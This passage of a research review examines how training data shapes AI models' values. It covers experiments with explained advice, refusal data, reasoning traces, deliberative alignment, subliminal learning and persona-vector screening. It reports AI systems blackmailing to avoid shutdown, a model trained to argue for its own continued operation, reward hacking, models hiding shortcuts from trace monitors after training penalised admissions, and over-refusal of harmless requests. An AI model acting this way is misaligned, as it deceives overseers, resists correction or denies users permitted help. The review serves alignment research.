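The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on each version and gave them 200 new prompts. The copies trained on either version with moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the copy trained on practical reasons. Because the advice was meant to stay the same, this is better evidence for the effect of reasons than Anthropic's comparison. However, the judge scored how much concern a response expressed, so a model could raise its score by repeating the moral language it had learned without changing its advice. The test does not show whether the model would treat animals better when it had to make a choice.

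Reasons also strengthened an undesirable trait. In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained the same small model to argue for its own continued operation. Training on responses that gave the model a personal stake in continuing produced the strongest self-preservation in 36 simulated conversations. In one conversation, a user at a university help desk repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running through a system change. The comparison responses gave other reasons for continuing, such as disruption to users. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of reason, and it gives no evidence that explanations teach good values more effectively than bad ones.

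The results also depended on which model rewrote the responses. Both traits became stronger when GPT-4.1 rewrote them than when Qwen did so itself, but accuracy fell further on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The trained models scored about 57 to 60 percent with rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 67 to 69 percent with Qwen's own rewrites and about 73 percent before training. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by having Claude Sonnet 4 write its own training data, but a developer who copies the method using another company's model as the writer may run into it.

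### When a sentence without a reason works

A much simpler experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of a reason. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems with boxed answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as what gift to buy. In some versions, they added the same sentence to the start of every training response.

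| Sentence at the start of each training response | Non-maths answers in a box (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5 |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5 |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5 |

The statement about boxing had the largest effect, but a sentence that never mentions boxes produced about 60 percent of the gain. The researchers cannot explain this, but they suggest the sentence may lead the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. Other neutral sentences raised the rate only to between 21.5 and 24.7 percent. Without these controls, the experiment would have looked like overwhelming evidence that giving the model reasons works.

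Even the most effective sentence states a policy without giving a reason. It probably works because the model writes the sentence in its new answers and then acts consistently with it. The model still boxed 97.4 percent of its non-maths answers when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss.

Something similar may happen in the honeypots. Before training on difficult advice, a model facing shutdown called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and chose it. In Anthropic's example from after training, the model worked through five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. If training mainly taught the model to write out ethical considerations before acting, its good behaviour might depend on doing so. A test that required the model to act without writing anything first would help show whether it does.

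The effect of a fixed opening also appears in *Refuse without Refusal*, a more direct study of reasons in safety data. The study used 256 refusals from the collection by Bianchi and colleagues, in versions that kept only the sentence that declines, only the reason, or both. It mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained several base models on the result. The table gives percentages for two of these models.

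| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless lookalikes answered** | | |
| Declining sentence only | 48 | 56 |
| Sentence and reason | 39 | 49 |
| Reason only | 71 | 75 |
| **Compliance on jailbreak-style tests** | | |
| Declining sentence only | 25 | 27 |
| Sentence and reason | 21 | 16 |
| Reason only | 20 | 15 |

Adding a reason to the refusal made both models more resistant to jailbreaks, although the gain was small in Llama. Training on the reason alone, without the sentence declining the request, preserved that resistance and made the models much more helpful. When asked how to blow up a balloon, for example, Llama refused after training on complete refusals but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. But compliance with openly harmful requests rose slightly, from 2 to 6 percent for Llama on one of two tests.

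The kind of reason also mattered. Llama answered 80 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when the reasons named the specific act and its danger, compared with 66 percent when they referred only to "this type of query" or similar. Specific reasons seem to help a model tell such requests from dangerous ones. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on good explanations, but the result covers only refusals in small models, not how they act as agents.

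The study also supports the warning from the boxing experiment. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason reduced the share of lookalikes that Llama answered from 71 to 44 percent. That drop was nearly as large as the one caused by a stock refusal, even though the phrase has no connection to safety. In both experiments, a repeated opening apparently made the trained behaviour spread to situations where it did not belong, whatever the opening meant. Comparisons between explained and unexplained responses therefore need to control for how varied the responses are, as well as for what they contain.

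### The habits of whoever wrote the answers

Anthropic first found that training on thousands of examples of resisted temptation had little effect, but this may not be related to whether the examples gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses, and it gave in to such temptations fairly often. The filter removed the examples in which it gave in but kept its other responses. If those responses carried less obvious signs of its habits, training on them would reinforce the character that the researchers wanted to change.

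The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found this kind of transfer in Gemini 3 Flash. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), they trained the base model on 10,000 ordinary prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and varied only which model had written the answers. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers still committed blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test. The tendency largely disappeared when the model was trained on the original Olmo answers, which two other models had written. Answers by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave the same pattern.

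The team then looked at the 540 prompts on which either model's answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and the reverse prevented it. Yet dropping those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on blackmail. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini commits blackmail because it tends to play along with a fictional role, but the team is unsure why the behaviour persists without those prompts. Milder signs of the habit may remain in Gemini's other answers, or those answers may suggest a persona that would also commit blackmail.

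Ability might explain part of the difference, since a model cannot commit blackmail if it doesn't notice the opportunity. The model trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often. But it was also the least likely to commit blackmail when it did notice, so lower ability is not the whole explanation.

Anthropic's results fit this account reasonably well. Adding instructions to the system prompt and rewriting the responses both make the data more like what a better-behaved model would write. The explanations may then matter partly because they show the writer's character, much as insecure code appears to teach a model what kind of assistant would write it. On this view, well-behaved responses without explicit explanations could also work if they came from a writer with better habits. Google DeepMind's experiment used ordinary instructions as prompts, so it shows that such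 responses can reduce blackmail. But it does not compare them with explained advice, which could still work better or require less data.

In a related experiment, Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. Other stages, such as reinforcement learning, seem to contribute less. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

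### Unused tools and unfamiliar settings

Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that this training had not generalized to situations where Claude acts as an agent, so they tested whether more varied settings would help even if the user's request stayed the same.

The researchers took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it the usual first round of fine-tuning, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and jailbreaks. In the simple version, these came with a short system prompt or none. In the augmented version, they added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that might justify helping. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

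Mixing these environments with the simple ones made misbehaviour in the honeypots fall faster during training. The researchers call the improvement "small but significant" when describing the experiment, but they write in their introduction that such training substantially reduced misbehaviour. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. The user's requests stayed the same, which supports the view that variety in the setting improves behaviour separately from the quality of explanations. The result also fits the evidence from conditional misalignment that good behaviour learned in plain chat may not appear when the format changes.

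OpenAI has found broader transfer without giving the model explanations to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a reinforcement learning mix with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with a list of things a good response should do and mistakes it should avoid, and the model earned rewards for following the list. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. A good response withdraws the claim, doesn't invent a replacement, and says what the evidence does support.

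Compared with a model trained on the standard mix with the same amount of computation, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model became less deceptive when using tools, although the added data did not specifically train good behaviour with tools. In a stricter test, the added conversations covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests for deception and cheating on code.

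These results make it less likely that difficult advice helps only on Anthropic's models and tests. In a separate study comparing documents with conversations, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind also found that training on difficult-advice conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash's conduct, even though the responses showed a trait without mentioning it. But neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind compared explained responses with unexplained ones, and OpenAI's scoring could itself reward explanations, for instance when a good response had to state a plan's remaining risk. The evidence from outside Anthropic is therefore stronger for training on hard, realistic requests than for the claim that explanations are what make such training work.

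## Do reasoning traces carry values?

Anthropic turned off the model's private reasoning in its ethical-advice data, so the success of that data is not evidence for or against reasoning traces carrying values. Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer, and the trace is often much longer than the answer. Developers therefore need to know whether traces can teach a model good values, and whether traces about other subjects can weaken the values it has.

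### How a trace enters training

In supervised fine-tuning, a trace is simply more text to imitate. For a question q, a trace c and an answer a, with T tokens in the trace and answer together, the training loss becomes

L = −(1/T) · [log P(c | q) + log P(a | q, c)]

where each log probability is a sum over tokens. If the trace has 980 tokens and the refusal after it has 20, the trace supplies 98 percent of the terms. A set of refusals with long traces is therefore mostly a set of examples of reasoning.

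In reinforcement learning, the model writes the trace itself, and the reward usually depends only on the answer. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer, whether or not it helped. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as it went through reinforcement learning aimed only at ability. If the grader also sees the trace, the reward directly affects how the trace is worded.

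Traces can influence decisions because the model predicts its answer from everything before it, including the trace. The probability of an answer is

P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) · P(a | q, c)

summed over all possible traces. Training can change which traces the model writes, or how it acts after writing them. If the answer would be about equally likely after any trace, the trace only adds words.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied models distilled from a stronger one (trained to imitate its output). For some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite decisions about whether to refuse. The same patterns appeared in different models distilled from the same teacher, so they probably came from the teacher's traces. But Baines and colleagues saw a model quote its Charter word for word and then choose the cheaper crew that the Charter ruled out.

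Traces may pass on a habit that the answers don't show. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that a model learned to cheat on coding tests from data in which every solution was honest. Half of the traces in the data contained a mention of a test case, 32 percent contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent contained a remark that a test was wrong. A reader of the post suggested that some problems are hard to cheat on, so a model inclined to cheat may talk about cheating without doing it. A filter that checks only the answers would keep those examples.

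### Deliberative alignment

The best-known way to put safety reasoning into traces is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024 for OpenAI's o-series, its first reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it a request along with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. Another model that can see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
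3. Remove the policy from the prompt, then fine-tune the model on the request, trace and answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

The third step matters most because the policy is no longer in the prompt, so the model can only reproduce the trace by learning what the policy says and when it applies. Earlier methods used written rules to decide which answers were better, but the model saw only the answers and had to infer the rules.

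In one example, a user asks for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, for use on a pornographic website. The request is in a simple letter-substitution code, and the user tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that the code is a trick to get around the policy, then refuses in one line.

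OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong results on safety situations unlike the training data. However, o1 could reason before answering and the other models did not, so the comparison cannot show how much of o1's advantage came from training on safety traces. OpenAI later used the method for o3, and in 2025 it added "safe-completion" training, which builds on the method and aims to help users as far as safety allows instead of only deciding whether to refuse.

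The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the method teaches a model to follow written rules, which is different from having good values. He thinks it can help a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a fixed set of rules, but would only make a badly motivated model better at doing the wrong thing. OpenAI's published results can't settle this, because they mainly measure whether the model complies with requests its policy forbids. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) later had models reason about example cases as well as rules, which they present as a way to improve safety without losing helpfulness.

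### What smaller models learn from a teacher's traces

OpenAI's model generated its own traces, but developers of smaller models often use traces from a stronger one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this approach with a range of teacher models and six student models of up to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were given the relevant policy and reasoned about harmful and harmless requests. The students were then trained, without the policy, on the responses that passed a safety classifier.

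Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. Training on traces from a weak teacher, with 1.5 billion weights, also cut the largest student's score on general tests by about half.

The students learned to reason in the teacher's style but still gave some harmful answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each request, many students that had failed on a single try gave a safe response more than half the time. The researchers then compared each trained student with its original version by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions over the L tokens of the request and response:

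D = (1/L) · Σₗ KL(P_trained(· | t₁ … tₗ₋₁) ‖ P_original(· | t₁ … tₗ₋₁))

Harmful responses had a lower average divergence, and the two versions' internal activations were also more similar on them. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the harmful responses come from the original model's behavior, which remained after the training. Part of this pattern is expected, because safety training mostly teaches new ways to refuse, and a refusal will differ more from what the original model would write.

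The finding can be used to choose, out of eight responses, the one whose activations are least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered scores by 11 percent on general knowledge and 8 percent on maths, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes. The method still reduced successful attacks after reinforcement learning, so this training had not removed the old habits either.

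### Harmless traces can weaken safety

Traces about maths and code can affect safety even though they contain no safety policy. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 problems in maths, code and general reasoning, each with a long trace and an answer. None of the data was harmful. A keyword search flagged 1.5 percent of the examples, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in a scientific context.

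The training roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled. Zhu and colleagues also tested a remedy, described below. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Safety quiz accuracy | Science quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, original | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| Trained on traces | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| Trained on traces with the remedy | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
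| 7 billion weights, original | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 |
| Trained on traces | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 |
| Trained on traces with the remedy | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 |

This effect, called reasoning-induced misalignment, did not appear consistently. Zhu and colleagues count a case only if safety falls while reasoning stays as good or improves. Neither of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model met this definition. Gemma 3 4B showed mixed changes in safety and got worse at competition maths, while Ministral 3 3B lost much of its reasoning ability but did not fulfill harmful requests more often. Some of these results are hard to interpret because the definition excludes models that become both less safe and worse at reasoning.

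The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen model on 10,000 step-by-step maths solutions with no markers separating the trace from the answer. That run did not meet the definition either, because reasoning got worse. The solutions came from a different dataset and differed in several other ways, so comparing the runs cannot establish that traces caused the original effect. A better control would use the same problems and final answers with the traces removed. The harm was concentrated in responses where the model reasoned at length, which is some indirect evidence that the traces caused it.

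Zhu and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' activations. They used examples to find one direction that separates refusing from complying and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, these directions were slightly opposed, so training that improves reasoning could push the model away from refusing. The relationship was weak, with an average similarity of about 0.13 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect match. But harmful requests that moved the activations further from refusal tended to show a larger loss of safety.

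Their remedy discourages this movement during training. If h is the model's activation in one layer and s is the refusal direction, the movement is

d = (h_trained − h_original) · s

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a constant times the average of d² over selected layers. This brought harmful responses back to about their original rate without adding any safety examples, though both models did slightly worse on the science quiz than before training. In the larger model, the remedy worked partly by making long reasoning less common.

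After ordinary training on traces, a simple classifier could still use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy, but another classifier could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it, much like the fine-tuned models whose refusals had weakened without any traces. Alternatively, a model that has learned to reason first may decide later, while writing its trace, so the outcome cannot be predicted from its activations before the trace. The paper also cites Yong and Bach, who found that after training on harmless reasoning data, models can reason themselves out of their safety training.

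### Refusals that fail at the end of a trace

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model is to refuse at each point in its reasoning trace. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations at the end of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it to each token of the trace. The classifier's output is called the refusal score.

In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high for most of the trace. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied. Safer models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to these models' failure to refuse.

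The refusal score may partly reflect the subject of the request, because the classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and on other answers from ordinary chats. Experiments on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, provide stronger evidence. A few heads lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace, and disabling 3 percent of the heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10 percent.

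Yin and colleagues then ranked about 40,000 safety examples by how far the score fell from its peak during the reasoning to its value at the end, and trained on the 700 with the largest drops. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 7 billion weights.

| Safety examples | Plain harmful requests (8B) | Plain harmful requests (7B) | Disguised requests (8B) | Disguised requests (7B) |
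|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| About 21,600, chosen by keyword | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| About 5,600, chosen by a safety model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement and preserved slightly more of the models' general ability than training on the full set. However, more attacks succeeded than with the full set in every column of the table. The researchers also didn't test a random sample of 700, which matters because small sets often work well. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for strong protection. The ranking may therefore add less than the table suggests.

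As with the refusal data for ordinary chat models, a little safety data seems to restore a decision the model was already close to making.

### The same examples with and without traces

Researchers can test what traces contribute by training one model on examples with traces and another on the same examples without them. Few have done this, and the closest comparisons are mostly about refusals.

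Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared refusal data with reasoning-style safety data in models that accept images as well as text. Both made the models about equally safe, but the reasoning data preserved more of their general usefulness. They then rewrote a set of safety examples to include reasoning about the risks before each answer, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. The model's overall trustworthiness score rose from 48.45 to 69.66. But they also replaced the part of the model that processes images with a more robust version, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

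The benefit to usefulness fits other results with reasoning models. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on short, formulaic refusals can restore a model's refusals but substantially weaken its reasoning. One likely reason is that such examples teach the model to stop reasoning. If so, including reasoning traces in the training examples would protect the model's abilities even if it learned nothing about values from their content.

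*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that adding reasoning about written guidelines to ordinary refusal training improves protection against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly followed the guidelines, so stricter selection may explain some of the gain. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports fewer needless refusals after adding a written reflection to the safety examples, but a more advanced model wrote the reflections. Text that the user sees can bring the same benefit, since the advantage of reasons alone in *Refuse without Refusal* held with up to 2,048 safety examples.

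Some evidence also suggests that elaborate moral reasoning is unnecessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which simple reasoning gave safety comparable to that of elaborate reasoning. Traces also don't prevent over-refusal by themselves. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained only on safety data refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced these refusals, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.3–2.0 percent to 4.0–7.3 percent.

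Researchers disagree about whether training a model to imitate safety traces harms its reasoning. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) report in *Beyond SFT* that it does, and that it improves safety inconsistently. They recommend reinforcement learning instead. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that reasoning stayed stable with a moderate learning rate but declined markedly at higher ones, so differences in training settings may explain part of the disagreement.

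Dubiński and colleagues came closest to isolating the trace in their work on conditional misalignment. Deleting the reasoning and keeping the answers removed only a small part of the protection. A direct test of values could train three models on Anthropic's ethical advice. The first would get the advice alone, the second would get it after a trace that weighs the dilemma, and the third would get it after an equally long trace about something irrelevant. Testing the models on honeypots, with reasoning switched on and off, would then show whether the content of the traces changed their conduct.

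### When training penalises the trace

Developers also use traces to judge a model's values, since a model that plans to cheat may write down the plan. But traces were never a complete record, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned before most of the experiments above. Training can make the record worse, as Google found when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

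Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes Google's analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and Dragan and Popa (2026) present Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

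A rough calculation suggests that the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them, even though a count of suspicious words in its traces would have made it seem more honest. If the signs of shortcuts in its solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

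Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The result comes from one small run, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for several incidents similar to Google's ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace). Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading traces, and it credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding this training pressure on its own models. Those models seem quite willing to write that they intend to misbehave.

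A trace that admits to a bad intention is therefore better evidence about a model's values than a clean trace, especially if the developer can't rule out that training penalised such admissions. Some models may be able to adjust their traces even if training never penalised admissions. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A developer who trains a model only on traces that sound principled could also teach it to leave out its doubts and temptations, although Google's experiment did not test training by imitation.

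## Can a developer tell from a dataset what character it will teach?

Some data can change a model's preferences even though nobody can find those preferences in the text. A developer who chooses between refusals, advice and documents, however, assumes that what a reader can see in the data predicts what a model will learn from it. Reliable predictions of this kind could help developers avoid many expensive mistakes, because inspecting a dataset usually costs less than training a model on it and testing the result.

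### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested how general the effect is in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeating the experiment with three open models. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves a particular animal or person, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the system prompt. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

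When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. Nothing visible in the teacher's lists of numbers suggested this would happen. A classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The effect varied widely. The Qwen student became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though usually less strongly.

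Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. One proposed explanation is that a prompt about owls slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens, including digits, in a way that depends on the network. In a copy of that network, a shift towards loving owls would reproduce those changes, so training on the digits makes the shift more likely. A few tokens carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens account for about 70 percent of the measured difference in a sequence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer mostly disappears when training skips the positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

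The strength of the effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. When they updated all the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. When they trained only the smallest kind of adapter, the rate was 87 percent. (For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training can change 16.8 million numbers, while this adapter has 8,192.)

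Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of adapters, of which LoRA is the most common type. Feng and colleagues found that the effect also grows when training penalises large updates or uses more distinct examples. They suggest that all these constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the preference behind the numbers may be a simple way to fit them.

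Nief and colleagues also showed that a test can easily miss what a student has learned if it uses a different context from training, as with conditional misalignment. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under a prompt that called it Qwen.

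### When neutral text is not neutral

Many developers have a model reword text for training, and the reworded text can pass on that model's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a dolphin-loving version of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that another model rated as faithful, and removed any with words related to dolphins. After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano chose the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was 18 points when the dolphin-loving model had paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The effect was strong for two of the five animals tested and weak or uncertain for the others.

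A label such as "neutral" therefore describes the text but not its effect. A developer also needs to know which model wrote the data, what that model was like and whether it shares a base model with the one being trained. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. Many of the datasets in experiments on character need this check because a language model wrote them. Most of these replications concern harmless preferences, although Gisler and colleagues say that Cloud's group also transferred misalignment through numbers.

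Hidden preferences can sometimes pass between unrelated models, but the text then seems to keep faint traces of them. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the thing it prefers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that such filters do not reliably remove the bias, even when they are designed to look for it specifically. But simple text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, could reveal the bias's topic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automated search for a prompt that would explain the data. The search recovered prompts that reflect the hidden trait, including from preference data.

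Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of such data without training on it. They averaged the original model's activations over the data, then added this average to its activations while it answered questions such as who its favourite leader is. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, reading the data, had detected any of the biases. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in percent.

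| Target of the hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but a developer who relied on it would have expected a mild preference for Reagan instead of a near-certain one. For New York, training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference, so the effect the method missed had little to do with the hidden bias. The results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. They also knew which preferences to ask about, and a developer with an unfamiliar dataset would not.

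### Scoring data with persona vectors

Researchers can also screen data for a particular trait, such as malice. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called persona vectors. Researchers record a model's activations while it gives malicious answers and while it gives ordinary ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. For a request x with a training answer y, the score is

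v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the model's activation and y′ is the answer the model would have given without training. A high score means that the training answer is more malicious, by this measure, than what the model would have written. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how the score works. Here v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Training answer | Its activation | Activation for the model's own answer | Score |
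|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on humiliating a colleague | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 3.4 − 1.4 = 2.0 |
| A villain's speech for a play | (3, 2) | (3, 1.5) | 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 |

Both training answers lie equally far along the malice direction. But the model would have written a similar speech anyway, so training on it should change little. A faster version of the method, which leaves out the model's own answer, would score both examples 3.4.

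Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested both versions on datasets in which half the examples were bad. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how malicious it had become. The scores worked well for bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the malicious answers used in testing. The scores were much less reliable for maths solutions with mistakes, where the faster version sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. A slower method that estimates how each example would change the weights did better, but took about eight times as long as the full score.

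Training on all of a real collection of human-written conversations raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the faster version rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss on a conversation benchmark. This is useful, though even the full collection added little malice.

Comparing different datasets is harder. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained models on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness for each subject. Within a subject, worse answers generally scored higher for dishonesty. But across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty score barely correlated with how misaligned the trained model became (0.05). The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism, but a developer would not have known in advance which trait would predict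 misalignment. Persona vectors can therefore help rank versions of one dataset, but they don't provide a cutoff that works for every dataset.

The same researchers then taught a model false versions of 12 facts, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. They made two datasets for each fact. For the first, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent account of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions and accounts before training. Training on the first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two kinds had similar scores on all eight persona vectors. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of these datasets.

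Misalignment was greatest when the trained model's activations still marked the true version of the fact as true, which a developer can check only after training. For the wrong answers in the four subjects, though, how strongly the original model disbelieved the answers was a good predictor of misalignment, and a developer can measure that before training. Stronger disbelief went with more misalignment, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject on general questions, although each correlation was calculated from only five levels of wrongness.

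### Predicting changes in values

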